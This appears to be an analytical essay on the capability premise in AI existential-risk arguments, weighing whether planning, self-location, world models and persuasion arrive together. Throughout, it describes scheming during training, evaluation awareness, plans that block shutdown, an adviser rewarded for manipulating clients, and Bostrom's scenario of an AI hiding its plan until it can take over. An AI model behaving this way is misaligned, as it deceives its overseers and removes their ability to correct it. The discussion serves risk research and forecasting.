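# Splitting the "advanced capability" premise of AI risk arguments into separately forecastable abilities

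## The capability premise and the abilities inside it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. Several writers have argued for this risk using a list of premises that, if all true, lead to the catastrophe. Some assign a probability to each premise and multiply the probabilities. An early premise in most of these lists, the capability premise, is that it will become possible to build AI systems able to threaten human control.

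It tends to get one probability, although it covers a good deal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed an influential argument that they call the Problem of Power-Seeking, on which "advanced" AI systems would, under certain assumptions, probably seek power in dangerous ways. What would such a system have to be good at? Four abilities come up again and again:

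- self-location, a system's knowledge that facts about AI models apply to itself, and of the situation it is now in;
- long-horizon planning, which means choosing and carrying out many dependent steps towards a distant goal;
- an accurate world model, meaning an internal representation that predicts how the environment changes and what actions do to it, together with the ability to keep it correct over a long task (world-model maintenance);
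- persuasion, or changing what people think and do.

On the joint-arrival view, these abilities develop together, so one forecast can cover them all. On the separate-arrival view, they can develop at different times or in different systems, so each needs its own forecast. In *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) already treated "advanced" as having more than one threshold by tying the word to whichever danger is under discussion. By his definition, an AI system is advanced enough once people have to start thinking about that danger, which happens at different points for different dangers.

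### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave one of the most explicit versions of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It covers the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true. "APS" is his abbreviation for systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

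| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed APS systems do seek power in such ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
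| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith would have added one or two percentage points for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises, and he warned that the numbers were unstable. His low-end and high-end guesses gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

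In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note has no new figures for the separate premises, but a higher probability for the capability premise alone cannot explain the increase. The probabilities of the other five premises multiply to about 7.9%, so the product would stay below 10% even if APS systems were certain to become possible.

Carlsmith based his 65% for the capability premise mostly on forecasts that he and others had made elsewhere, and by his own account he spent little time on it. In a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070 was more than 65%. The median forecast on the site Metaculus was 54% for parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040. Among surveyed experts, the median probability of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 was over 30% or over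 50%, depending on the wording of the question.

All of these forecasts are about general AI progress, and none is specifically about planning or strategic awareness. The 65% is therefore an estimate of general progress applied to a definition with several parts. Applying it this way is reasonable if any machine able to do every job would also have to plan and understand its position, which is the joint-arrival view. Someone who doubts that view has no particular reason to accept the 65%.

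Carlsmith knew that a short list of premises can hide assumptions. In an appendix, he restated the argument with three premises, and also in versions that conclude that things will go well. None of these versions splits the capability premise. He wrote that expanding the argument into many more premises "might well be valuable", but he did not attempt it.

### What an APS system is

A system has advanced capability, in Carlsmith's sense, if it "outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks" that give significant power to whoever does them very well. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, social persuasion and manipulation, and strategy in business, war or politics. The system can be a group of interacting smaller systems, as long as together they more or less fully automate the task. It doesn't have to be as good as people at everything, so the condition is weaker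 than "human-level AI" or "superintelligence" as most writers use those terms.

He conceded that this standard is imprecise. How much power a skill brings depends on the world around it, which may change a lot before 2070. A system that could break into most computers of 2021 might fail against the defences of its own time.

Carlsmith also set the standard low on purpose. He said he was leaning towards a condition that is necessary for danger rather than sufficient, so some systems will meet it and pose little threat, even in large numbers. He had yet to hear of a good threshold that was both necessary and sufficient, and doubted that one exists. The condition is only approximately necessary, since he allowed that systems that fall short of it might seek power too. The capability premise could therefore come true before anyone has built a system that could disempower humanity, and the later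 premises have to establish that danger.

The second property is agentic planning. A system has it if it "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", and relies on models of the world to do so. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The person uses a model of which actions lead to which results, and picks the actions whose predicted results score well by their own criteria. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify unless it wrote the plan to achieve one of its objectives.

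An agentic planner need not have long-term or constant objectives, or be able to learn while in use. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a board game or video game and uses it to choose moves, counts as one, but a thermostat does not. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, uses complex strategies over long stretches of play, but Carlsmith left open whether it does something close enough to planning.

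Strategic awareness builds on planning. A strategically aware system makes its plans using models broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the models would let the system answer certain questions about as well as a human could, such as "what would happen if I tried to stop humans from turning me off". AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, fails this test because it models only the game. In Carlsmith's view, self-driving cars failed too.

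### Where the four abilities fit

Persuasion is the easiest to place. It is one of the power-granting tasks, alongside research, strategy, engineering and hacking.

Long-horizon planning and world-model maintenance both belong to agentic planning, but the fit is loose. Carlsmith's definition sets no minimum length for a plan, so long-horizon planning is a stronger condition than his. It is also closer to what his later premises require, since gaining power over a society is unlikely to take only a few steps. Much the same is true of world-model maintenance. The definition of strategic awareness requires only "reasonable accuracy" at the moment of planning, but a plan that runs for weeks will go wrong if the system doesn't update its model after the first day.

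Carlsmith moved some way towards the stronger conditions in a February 2025 essay, part of a series on how to solve the alignment problem. He listed the conditions an AI system must meet before it seeks power in the way that people worry about. The system must be capable of planning, and its planning must drive what it does. It must be coherent enough to carry a plan through. Its world models must be good enough for it to notice routes to power. And it must care about consequences over a long enough period for the power to be useful. He thought that existing AI agents already met many of these conditions.

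The last item on that list is easy to confuse with long-horizon planning, which is an ability. Caring about what happens in five years is a motive. A system could be very good at thousand-step projects and not care what happens after they end.

Self-location is the hardest to place, because the definition of strategic awareness covers power, humans and the environment but doesn't mention it. Reading self-location into the definition is an interpretation, though a natural one. Carlsmith's test questions contain the word "I", and a system can hardly work out what would happen if it resisted being turned off without some idea of what it is and who could turn it off.

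He also refers to a closely related concept, where the link is explicit. *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an agent that understands its own situation, including that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, and that the programmers around it have beliefs and goals it can model. Yudkowsky's example is that we need not worry about an AI system protecting its off-switch until the system knows that it has one and that pressing it would stop the system from achieving its other goals. This requires general knowledge of what off-switches do, and also self-location, which here means the system knowing that a particular machine has an off-switch and that it is that machine.

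*Situational awareness* is the more common term for this area. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with the old search for language in apes, the concept depends on the difference between third-party and first-party understanding. A model may have third-party knowledge of how developers evaluate language models without using it to behave differently when it is itself being evaluated. Telling a test from real use is called evaluation awareness, and it is only one part of self-location.

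Carlsmith himself gives a serious reason for doubt in his later report *Scheming AIs* (2023). It separates general information about the world from "self-locating" information, such as which lab is training the model, on what reward signal and in what year. He was unsure how much self-locating information a model would need before it could start scheming, by which he means performing well in training to get power later. A model might reason that, whoever it is and whatever the year, it will achieve its goals better if it scores well now and gains influence afterwards.

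That argument suggests that a system may need only a little self-location to count as strategically aware. The model in the example still has to grasp that it is in training and that its behaviour now affects its prospects. But a system that cannot name its developer, or cannot reliably tell a test from real use, may still know enough about itself to qualify.

### Required and replaceable abilities

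With the mapping in place, the definition of an APS system has this shape:

*planning* AND *a broad world model* AND *self-location* AND (*research* OR *strategy* OR *engineering* OR *hacking* OR *persuasion* OR some combination of these)

Everything outside the brackets is required, so a system that cannot plan is not an APS system, however good it is at chemistry. The words "some set of tasks" inside the brackets mean that any sufficiently powerful set qualifies, so other abilities can substitute for persuasion. Even if AI systems always remained mediocre at changing people's minds, the capability premise could still come true through hacking or weapons research.

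Carlsmith wrote that APS systems don't need to outperform humans in every strategically important domain. He gave examples of specialised systems that would be dangerous with a single strong skill: one that breaks into computers and copies itself, one that designs a new virus, and one that swings an election through social manipulation. Persuasion is only one way for a system to get people to do things for it. Carlsmith also lists payment, promises and threats.

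An AI system that offers money or makes threats does not need to be more persuasive than the best humans, but it still has to communicate and would need some skill in dealing with people.

The skills that can satisfy the capability premise are not equally dangerous. Carlsmith thought that an APS system skilled in one kind of scientific research, but not in hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, would be much less dangerous than a general one, while being about as useful for curing cancer. Both systems would satisfy the premise, so the choice of skills has little effect on whether it is true, but it greatly affects how likely the later premises are.

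The distinction matters for forecasting because a conjunction can be no more probable than its least probable part, whereas the chance that at least one of several alternatives arrives is no lower than the chance of the most likely one. Doubts about planning, which the capability premise requires, therefore count directly against it, while doubts about persuasion may barely lower its probability because persuasion is only one of several alternatives.

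The incentives premise already includes some of the doubt about the required abilities. Carlsmith put a 20% probability on there being no strong incentives to build APS systems, mainly because planning combined with strategic awareness might be less useful than it seems. Anyone who lowers the capability premise for the same reason risks counting that doubt twice.

### Three senses of "separable"

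Explaining what it would mean for one of these abilities to develop without the others requires a few terms from machine learning. Developers train a model by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Scale is the size of the model and the amount of computation used to train it. Post-training is further training that shapes how the model behaves, after it has learned from its main body of data. Carlsmith illustrates the general pattern with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, which first learned to predict text of all kinds and then had additional training for particular tasks such as coding. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

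People who call two abilities separable may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean that scores vary independently, so that across existing models a good result on a planning benchmark doesn't help predict the result on a persuasion benchmark. This is a statistical fact about a particular set of models. Expensive cars tend to have both powerful engines and good stereos, though the engine doesn't need the stereo. Similarly, scale could raise two scores together even if the abilities behind them were unrelated.

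They may mean that developers can train one ability without the other. Researchers can test this engineering claim directly by post-training a model for one ability and measuring whether the other changes. The claim can be true even if scores on the two abilities have always risen together, because developers may never have had a reason to train only one.

Or they may mean that neither ability requires the other. Sometimes the requirement goes only one way. Agentic planning requires some world model by definition, but a system might have a rich world model and never plan with it. Likewise, self-location requires a general picture of the world, but a system can have that picture without locating itself in it.

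These claims give each other only limited support. If planning requires a world model, no training method will produce planning without one. But many models could still have good world models and plan poorly, so scores on the two abilities might be only loosely related. A requirement is also easier to disprove than to prove. If the tests measure what they should, one system that plans well but cannot persuade anybody is enough to show that planning at that level does not require persuasion, while finding many systems that are good at both would not prove that it does.

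Correlated scores may be enough to support the joint-arrival view in a forecast, as long as developers keep training models roughly as they do now. Someone who wants to build a useful system without a dangerous ability has to know whether that ability can be separated from the useful ones in training. Claims about what an ability requires would settle the most, since they would also hold for future systems and unfamiliar training methods, but they are the easiest to get wrong. Carlsmith thought that arguments from how humans do a task to what an AI system will need for it had a "quite poor" record. In one of his examples, the self-driving cars of 2021 managed without much broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require it.

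## The case that the abilities arrive together

Writers on AI risk often assume, without argument, that the abilities arrive together. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list of circulating arguments from the research group AI Impacts, includes one in which AI systems become "highly competent" and another in which their abilities are "superior to those of humans", but neither specifies which abilities. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay about Carlsmith's argument, is more explicit. It notes that Carlsmith allows a system to be superhuman at some tasks and not others, but it then assumes a system that is superhuman at all the important ones and concedes that this is "not an innocuous assumption".

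People who defend the assumption argue that developers will want all the abilities in one system, that a single underlying capacity drives them all, and that each ability needs the others.

The case that these abilities will arrive together is strong. Companies want machines that can take over whole jobs, so they train models on harder and harder tasks. Whatever lets a model succeed at those tasks is likely to be fairly general, such as predicting the results of different actions and picking one with a good result. A model that can do this for a building project can also do it for a conversation, predicting what would change someone's mind, or for its own situation, predicting what might lead people to switch it off. Long projects also involve other people and unexpected events, so a model that lacked one of these abilities would keep failing, and its developers would keep training it until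 it succeeded.

Any of the three claims could still be false while the others are true, and different evidence bears on each.

### Developers will want them all in one system

Carlsmith assumes that people will want to automate powerful tasks such as research and business strategy. Under his incentives premise, he gives three reasons to expect that the systems doing this work will also plan and be strategically aware.

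One reason the abilities may arrive together is that planning and strategic awareness are both useful. Planning works well in a complicated, unfamiliar environment that leaves little room for trial and error. For example, a company developing a new product can't launch it a thousand times and keep the version that sold best, so it has to predict the effects of different prices, suppliers and release dates before choosing among them. Many of the smaller jobs involved, such as gathering information and dividing up resources, also benefit from planning. Strategic awareness helps because the product's success also depends on other people, and a system that doesn't understand who can help or block it will miss ways of reaching its goal.

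Carlsmith thought that planning could help even a system that never acts in the world. For example, a forecasting system might do better if it planned which data to look at and which lines of reasoning to follow. He also quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who held that buyers want AI agents and that everything else is a substitute. On Branwen's account, people would rather reach their destination without driving than get good advice about which route to drive.

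The available training techniques are another reason the abilities might arrive together. Even if a task doesn't require planning, building a planner may be the most efficient way to automate it. Suppose an insurer wants to automate a rare type of claim but has only a few dozen past examples, too few to train a specialised system. Carlsmith thought most useful tasks might be short of data in this way. Developers would then want a system that can learn new tasks from very little data. The best way to get one might be to train planners in environments with many agents, using reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards for its actions), and then adapt them to particular jobs. The insurer would end up with a planner even though it only wanted its claims processed. Carlsmith compares this to a world where the only wood is flammable, so anybody who wants a table creates demand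 for flammable tables.

Something similar applies to strategic awareness. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which makes it hard to keep a model ignorant of its strategic situation. Even a model trained on this text for translation will also have learned a lot about computer security and AI companies.

The abilities might also appear as unintended by-products of training. A model that learns to predict text will sometimes have to predict the next line of a negotiation, and the best way to do that may be to work out what a good negotiator would try next. Carlsmith thought that training on a task like this could produce internal planning that the developers didn't expect and might be unable to detect. However, working out somebody else's plan is not agentic planning in his sense.

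Carlsmith put most weight on usefulness, and wrote that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful. He doesn't argue for this ranking at length, but part of the explanation is that the by-products argument also depends on usefulness, since training is more likely to produce planning by accident if planning helps with the task. Another part is that a new training method could remove the problem raised by the argument from techniques, but it wouldn't stop customers from wanting planners. He was cautious even about usefulness, because people may misjudge which abilities a task requires and a group of simpler systems might do a planner's job.

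Developments since 2021 mostly support him on planning. In 2021, one of his reasons for doubt was that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. By early 2025, he thought existing agents already met many of his conditions for power-seeking.

The case is weaker for the other abilities. Companies pay for advertising and sales, so there is a market for persuasion, but a separate product could serve it. Customers have no obvious reason to pay for a model that can tell a test from real use, so if that ability arrives with the others, it will probably be a by-product.

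This claim would be doubtful if customers kept choosing systems without planning or strategic awareness for the most valuable work, even when capable planners were available at a similar price.

### One capacity drives them all

Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's Arbital entry *Consequentialist cognition* when discussing by-products. "Consequentialist" here describes a system that chooses an action because it predicts a result it prefers, and is unrelated to the moral theory. Yudkowsky suggests that this kind of planning may be "a convergent or default outcome of optimizing anything hard enough", where optimising means searching through many possible designs for ones that score well.

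His example is natural selection, which has no mind and no model of the future. It favoured whatever reproduced, and eventually led to humans, who can imagine a future and plan how to reach it. Training an AI system is also a search, in this case for designs that score well. If the search is wide enough, some of the most effective designs may be planners, whether or not the developers wanted one.

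The planning Yudkowsky has in mind spans several subjects. A chess move can win a game, which helps to win a tournament, which brings prize money, which pays for a rental car, which gets someone to the supermarket for milk. An ordinary chess program handles only the first step. A system that could follow the whole chain would apply one skill to chess, money and transport, so someone who expects such a system has reason to expect its abilities to arrive together.

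Yudkowsky says only that planning "may to some extent" be a default outcome, and the example from evolution doesn't justify a stronger claim. It shows that strong optimisation can produce planners, but natural selection also produced spiders, which, on his account, don't need to foresee their prey to weave effective webs. Similarly, he says a program that has learned the video game Pong may just be repeating moves that won in the past, with no model of what moving the paddle does.

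Changing the environment is one way to tell these cases apart, because a planner can work out a new route while a system that repeats old successes will fail. If developers kept producing systems that did well on many hard tasks but failed whenever conditions differed from training, that would be evidence against the idea that planning emerges from strong optimisation.

Yudkowsky defended a broader version of the claim in a written conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, in September 2021. Ngo suggested that people might build AI systems that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic. Yudkowsky replied that someone who doesn't know what a task like proving theorems involves will imagine that "certain cognitive capabilities are more disjoint than they actually are". He compared separating such capabilities to building a system that drives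 red cars very well but couldn't, with a few alterations, drive blue ones.

Yudkowsky had two pieces of evidence. First, humans design cars using abilities that evolved for other purposes. Second, the economist Robin Hanson had argued years earlier that AI would need separate training in many specific domains, but GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalised more widely than even Yudkowsky had predicted.

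Ngo thought GPT-3 was also evidence for his side, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He added that ignorance can mislead in the other direction, because people who don't know how human abilities work will tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be much more likely to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. So our ignorance of how these abilities work doesn't favour either view.

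Ngo also described an AI scientist with very little self-awareness, in that it does not know it is an AI or that people are training it. Yudkowsky answered that whether a system must model itself to do science is a separate question from whether a system that does science could easily stumble into modelling itself. An AI scientist like Ngo's would show that science does not require self-modelling, but not that such systems are unlikely to stumble into it.

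A low score on a planning test doesn't refute the comparison with cars, because Yudkowsky's claim is about how little it would take to add the missing ability. A better test would be to take a model that reasons very well about science but plans badly, and measure how much training it needs to plan well. If it still planned badly after a lot of training on planning, the claim would look wrong. High correlations between test scores, which statisticians may summarise as a general factor, are weaker evidence, since scale alone could produce them.

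*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) provides some early evidence that different abilities share components. It hypothesises that long tasks depend on simpler abilities such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and presents small tests for them. Scores on a simple adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 (1 would be perfect) with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. These results were preliminary, and a link to programming scores is weak evidence about persuasion or self-location.

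### One ability can be used to acquire the rest

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a way for the abilities to end up together even if they start far apart. It is another version of the claim that one capacity drives the rest, except that here the capacity is skill at improving intelligence, and the system uses it to build what it lacks. In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI system trying to take control of the world:

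| Superpower | What the system could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, escaping human control, getting people to do what it wants |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure, escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport |
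| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. On his list, strategising is close to long-horizon planning, and social manipulation is close to persuasion. The list does not include world models or self-location, though a system could hardly strategise against humanity without them.

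Bostrom accepted that AI systems might have very uneven skills. But he thought a system that can raise its own intelligence has all other intellectual abilities within its "indirect reach", since it can build new skills, including empathy and political skill, as it needs them.

In his takeover scenario, human programmers do most of the work of improving the system until it is good enough at AI research to do most of that work itself. Its intelligence then rises very quickly, and it may develop whichever superpowers it still lacks. After this phase, it makes a long-term plan, which it hides until it is strong enough to act openly. A system that was very bad at dealing with people at the start could therefore be very persuasive by the time it became dangerous.

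Intelligence amplification may not be the only starting point. A participant in the same reading group suggested that a system with extraordinary social skills could get human AI researchers to improve it, and that one good at hacking or business could raise money for its own improvement.

How much this helps the joint-arrival view depends on how long the lagging abilities take to catch up. If a system needs a week to become persuasive, one forecast is enough, but if it needs five years, people will live with an uneven system in the meantime and will want to know which abilities it has. Some abilities may also be slow to acquire however clever the system is, because it has to learn from real people's reactions or from experiments that take time. Bostrom's argument would look weak if AI systems did most AI research but some of their other abilities still lagged for years despite serious efforts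 to improve them.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether greater intelligence brings greater power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over the world. Davis replied that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. A superintelligent system might be much more intelligent than us without being in charge of us, as elephants are with mice. If he is right, all the abilities could arrive together without creating the danger.

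### Each ability needs the others

Nate Soares argued for one such connection in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He reasoned that in a task such as a large and original engineering project, the world is too big to observe in full and plans keep running into unexpected obstacles. A system will therefore succeed only if it can understand each new obstacle, find a way round it and return to the same target instead of pursuing a different one.

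Soares concluded that succeeding at long tasks and behaving as if one wants things are "two sides of the same coin". He used "wants" only to describe behaviour. We don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples. A reviewer of his essay added that investors see language models' weak pursuit of distant goals as a fault for developers to fix, even though it may relieve safety researchers.

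Much of the argument carries over to the four abilities, even though wanting things is not one of them. Long projects require a world model that stays correct, and a theorem links competence at a range of goals to having a world model. Some obstacles will be people, and persuasion is one way of dealing with them. Others will be limits of the system itself, such as how much it can remember or which computers it can use, and dealing with those requires some self-location.

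For the most part, long-horizon planning depends on the other abilities, but they don't depend on it. For example, a model can change someone's mind in ten minutes without planning for the next day. Someone who forecasts long-horizon planning by 2030 should therefore also expect good world models by then. But evidence that models are already persuasive gives little reason to expect long-horizon planning soon.

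Soares wrote that his point seemed "almost tautological" to him, which makes it hard to test. If "wanting" is just a name for the behaviour that long tasks require, no system could succeed at them without it. It is easier to test whether those tasks require a world model, persuasion and self-location. A single system that reliably completed long projects in changing, unfamiliar surroundings, but did badly on sound tests of one of these abilities, would be evidence that the ability isn't required. Winning at chess wouldn't be enough, because a chess program can see the whole board and the rules never change.

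## The case that the abilities come apart

On the separate-arrival view, AI systems could together become better than people at nearly every task without any one of them having all four abilities. This could happen even if AI progress doesn't slow down, as long as developers can spread broad ability over many systems, much as a large company spreads its skills over its staff.

### Many services instead of one agent

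Drexler (2019) worked out this idea at length in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his model, which he called comprehensive AI services, a service is a task that a system does for someone, such as translating a letter or planning a car's route. Developing new services is also a service. When customers want something that no existing system can do, the development services build one that can. Together, the services could eventually do anything a single general agent could, but "no particular AI service will require all potential AI competencies".

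Drexler expected the division of labour to last because many fields share little knowledge. People learn organic chemistry and customer relations separately, and he saw little benefit in merging their daily work. He also cited a 2017 translation system in which one component passed sentence fragments to specialists picked from thousands of small networks. The networks all had the same design and specialised during training without anyone assigning them subjects. This is weak evidence for separate systems because all the specialists were parts of one product.

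His translation example bears more directly on the four abilities. A system that translated textbooks and political speeches superbly would need to know a great deal about chemistry, psychology and history. But its task is only to turn one text into another and then stop. If developers train it for both quality and efficiency, the training penalizes any computation it spends on something else. It could therefore have an excellent world model without ever making plans.

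Drexler also described a way to get good plans without persuasion. Suppose an AI adviser can recommend one of two plans to a client. Plan A is worth 10 and she has a 30% chance of following it, while plan B is worth 6 and has a 90% chance. Either plan is worth nothing if she ignores it. If developers train the adviser to get results, it will compare 10 × 0.3 = 3 with 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 and recommend B. It will also score better if it can talk her into agreeing, so the training rewards manipulation. Drexler proposed judging advice by how well things would go if the client followed it. The adviser then compares 10 with 6 and recommends A. Her chance of accepting no longer affects its score, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. He warned that competition could still favour appealing advice over good advice.

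Companies sell AI as a range of services, as Drexler's services model describes, but large language models have weakened his 2019 claim that generality was "a challenge, not a default". One model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, and developers adapt it to particular jobs afterwards. A customer who pays only for translation may be using a model that has most of the other abilities too.

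### Guessing what a task requires

Carlsmith distrusted the kind of inference that often leads people to expect the abilities to arrive together because humans use them together. Besides self-driving cars, he gave the examples of writing complex code and playing StarCraft well, which one might have expected to require high-level planning. By 2021 AI systems could do both to some extent, but it was unclear whether any of them planned. He similarly argued that someone who reasoned only from how useful planning is might wrongly conclude that squirrels bury nuts for the winter because they have a plan.

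He thought the inference fails because evolution shaped human minds under constraints that AI developers may not face, such as the need to fit the brain inside a skull.

However, his examples are weaker evidence than they might seem. If the StarCraft program plans internally, it isn't a counterexample. A task may also require an ability only at higher levels of performance. A model can write a short program in one go, but building a program over months requires deciding what to do first and changing the plan when a part doesn't work. Developers have since built coding agents that make and follow plans. So a claim that a task does or doesn't require planning means little unless it specifies the level of performance.

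Carlsmith also gave reasons why an economy might favour specialised systems. Developers can tune them more closely to one job, and buyers may avoid strategically aware planners because they are dangerous. But general systems also have advantages. A phone's torch and camera are worse than the best separate ones, but people carry the phone because one device is more convenient. A factory owner may likewise prefer a flexible robot to buying new machines whenever the product changes.

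### People with tools

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Grace (2022) questioned how much planning customers will want from AI systems. Customers want systems that pursue goals because this saves them the work of deciding how to reach those goals, but a modest degree of goal pursuit may be enough. Grace called systems with this modest degree "weak pseudo-agents". They make an outcome much more likely without looking for new ways to bring it about.

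Grace's example is a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might work very well in that house, but it wouldn't invent a new way of tidying, and nothing in its design would push it to become more of a planner. She also noted that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

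This seems right for tidying, but less so for harder goals. People can write rules for tidying a house because they already know how to do it, but they can't write rules for curing a disease that nobody has cured. A system that reliably found cures would have to devise new approaches. Weak pseudo-agents might therefore do much of the economy's work while customers still wanted planners for the hardest tasks, which are also the most likely to bring power.

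Grace's other point is that AI agents will have to compete with people who have good AI tools. An agent that makes pictures would have been far faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022 who could use an image generator. She thought agents would keep three advantages:

- For some abilities there may be no tool version, because training always produces an agent.
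- An agent can take the final goal into account at every step, while a tool that does one part of the job doesn't know what the goal is.
- Using an ability of one's own is smoother than using a tool.

The last of these matters mostly for quick, minor tasks. Somebody who is good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision can take the time to find a calculator. Grace therefore thought that people with tools might nearly keep up with agents on big projects such as advanced science, but fall behind where events move fast. If the gap is small, employers might choose a person with tools over an AI agent because they can't tell what the agent values.

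In that world the person supplies the long-horizon planning and the AI system supplies the research skill, so even a finished project doesn't require an AI system with both abilities. This division of labor may not last. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, begins her outline of the extinction argument with AI that can do everything better than humans. A person would have little to add to such AI, so the case that the abilities arrive separately applies mainly to the years before it exists.

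### A chief executive in parts

Suppose a company wants to automate the long-term planning of its chief executive. Carlsmith imagined dividing the job among several systems:

- one predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings;
- one generates plans for which the predictor forecasts high earnings;
- one predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical;
- one breaks the chosen plan into tasks and assigns them to further systems.

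None of these systems needs to be a strategic planner. The predictor never proposes anything, the generator writes plans but doesn't carry them out, and the last system divides up plans whether they are good or bad. When connected, though, they choose actions for their predicted results and then take those actions. Under Carlsmith's definition, a system made of parts that aren't planners can still be a planner. It qualifies if people can predict its behaviour by treating it as something that uses a model of the world to pursue objectives.

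The combination may also be strategically aware. Suppose the most profitable plan is to buy a rival's only supplier and lobby against a new safety law. To rate this plan correctly, the predictor must represent what control over suppliers and lawmakers would bring. It might also predict that earnings would fall if the board shut the planning system down. Plans that prevent a shutdown would then score well, even though no component represents itself as the thing the board might shut down. Ordinary knowledge about the company would partly substitute for self-location. The check by simulated judges might reject such plans, so the outcome would depend heavily on how good that check is.

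The main reply to the separate-arrival view is that companies can deploy systems that combine abilities found in separate models. A laboratory could test each of the four models, correctly find that none is a strategic planner, and sell them to a company that builds a strategic planner from them.

Combining models can even bring the danger forward. Say that one laboratory's model plans well from 2028 but has a good enough world model only from 2031, and that a rival's model acquires the same two abilities in the opposite order. No single model has both until 2031, but someone who connected the two models could have both in 2028. If t(a, m) is the date on which model m acquires ability a, then

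max over a of [min over m of t(a, m)] ≤ min over m of [max over a of t(a, m)]

The date by which each ability exists in at least one model can't be later than the date by which a single model has them all. But connecting separate models also takes time and may not work well. A planning model that can use another model's knowledge only through queries will miss whatever its queries don't cover.

Dividing the work does give people places to step in. For instance, the company could use human judges for the ethical check, though this would help only if they didn't approve everything. Carlsmith thought human judges might be a valuable safeguard, but he also expected growing pressure to automate the process as human slowness held it back more.

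Drexler expected less pressure of this kind, at least on strategy. Speed is critical in financial trading and missile defence, so people will hand those decisions to machines. A long-term strategy develops over months or years, and a system that could make excellent decisions could equally well offer people several excellent options. He therefore expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority. This is plausible when they have time to consider the options and can tell a good one from a bad one. If they can't, they may accept whatever the system lists first.

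Even so, Drexler did not think that services would be safe by default. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warned that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He also thought people would probably build general agents eventually unless someone actively prevented it.

### Catastrophe without agency

If planning lagged behind the other abilities, the resulting systems would not be APS systems, but they could still be dangerous because people could supply the planning. For example, an intelligence agency might have an AI system that is far better than any human at breaking into computers and manipulating people, but sets no goals and has no strategy. Officers would decide whom to target, when to act and when to hide, and the system would carry out the hacking and manipulation. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian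 nuclear centrifuges, is a small-scale precedent, because the people behind it supplied all the planning.

A catastrophe of this kind requires less of the AI system than Carlsmith's definition does, so the necessary technology can't arrive later than an APS system with the same skills and may arrive years earlier. This doesn't make the catastrophe more likely, because it also requires someone who has access to the system, is willing to use it this way, and is competent enough to succeed.

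The argument is stronger for catastrophes that require fewer decisions. Releasing an engineered virus takes few, and the virus then spreads on its own. Taking over a country requires many more, and a small group of people can supervise only a limited number at once. They could let the AI system make more of the decisions, but then they would be building an APS system. A system that behaves exactly like a strategic planner but isn't "really" planning would still count as one under Carlsmith's definition, which is based on what predicts the system's behaviour.

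Carlsmith gave a reason to worry less about systems that don't seek power. The power they already have limits the harm they can do, and they won't try to keep it when people step in to stop them. This is a good argument about accidents but a much weaker one about misuse, because a general who is using an AI system to seize power will resist attempts to stop it.

So the argument is fairly convincing for a catastrophe that needs only a few human decisions, but less convincing for a long struggle for control. It doesn't change Carlsmith's capability premise, because his argument is about AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. It adds another route to catastrophe, which needs its own probability.

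### Where the two views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions.

- Do scores on the different abilities move together? On the joint-arrival view, a model that is unusually good at planning for its scale should tend to be unusually good at the others too.
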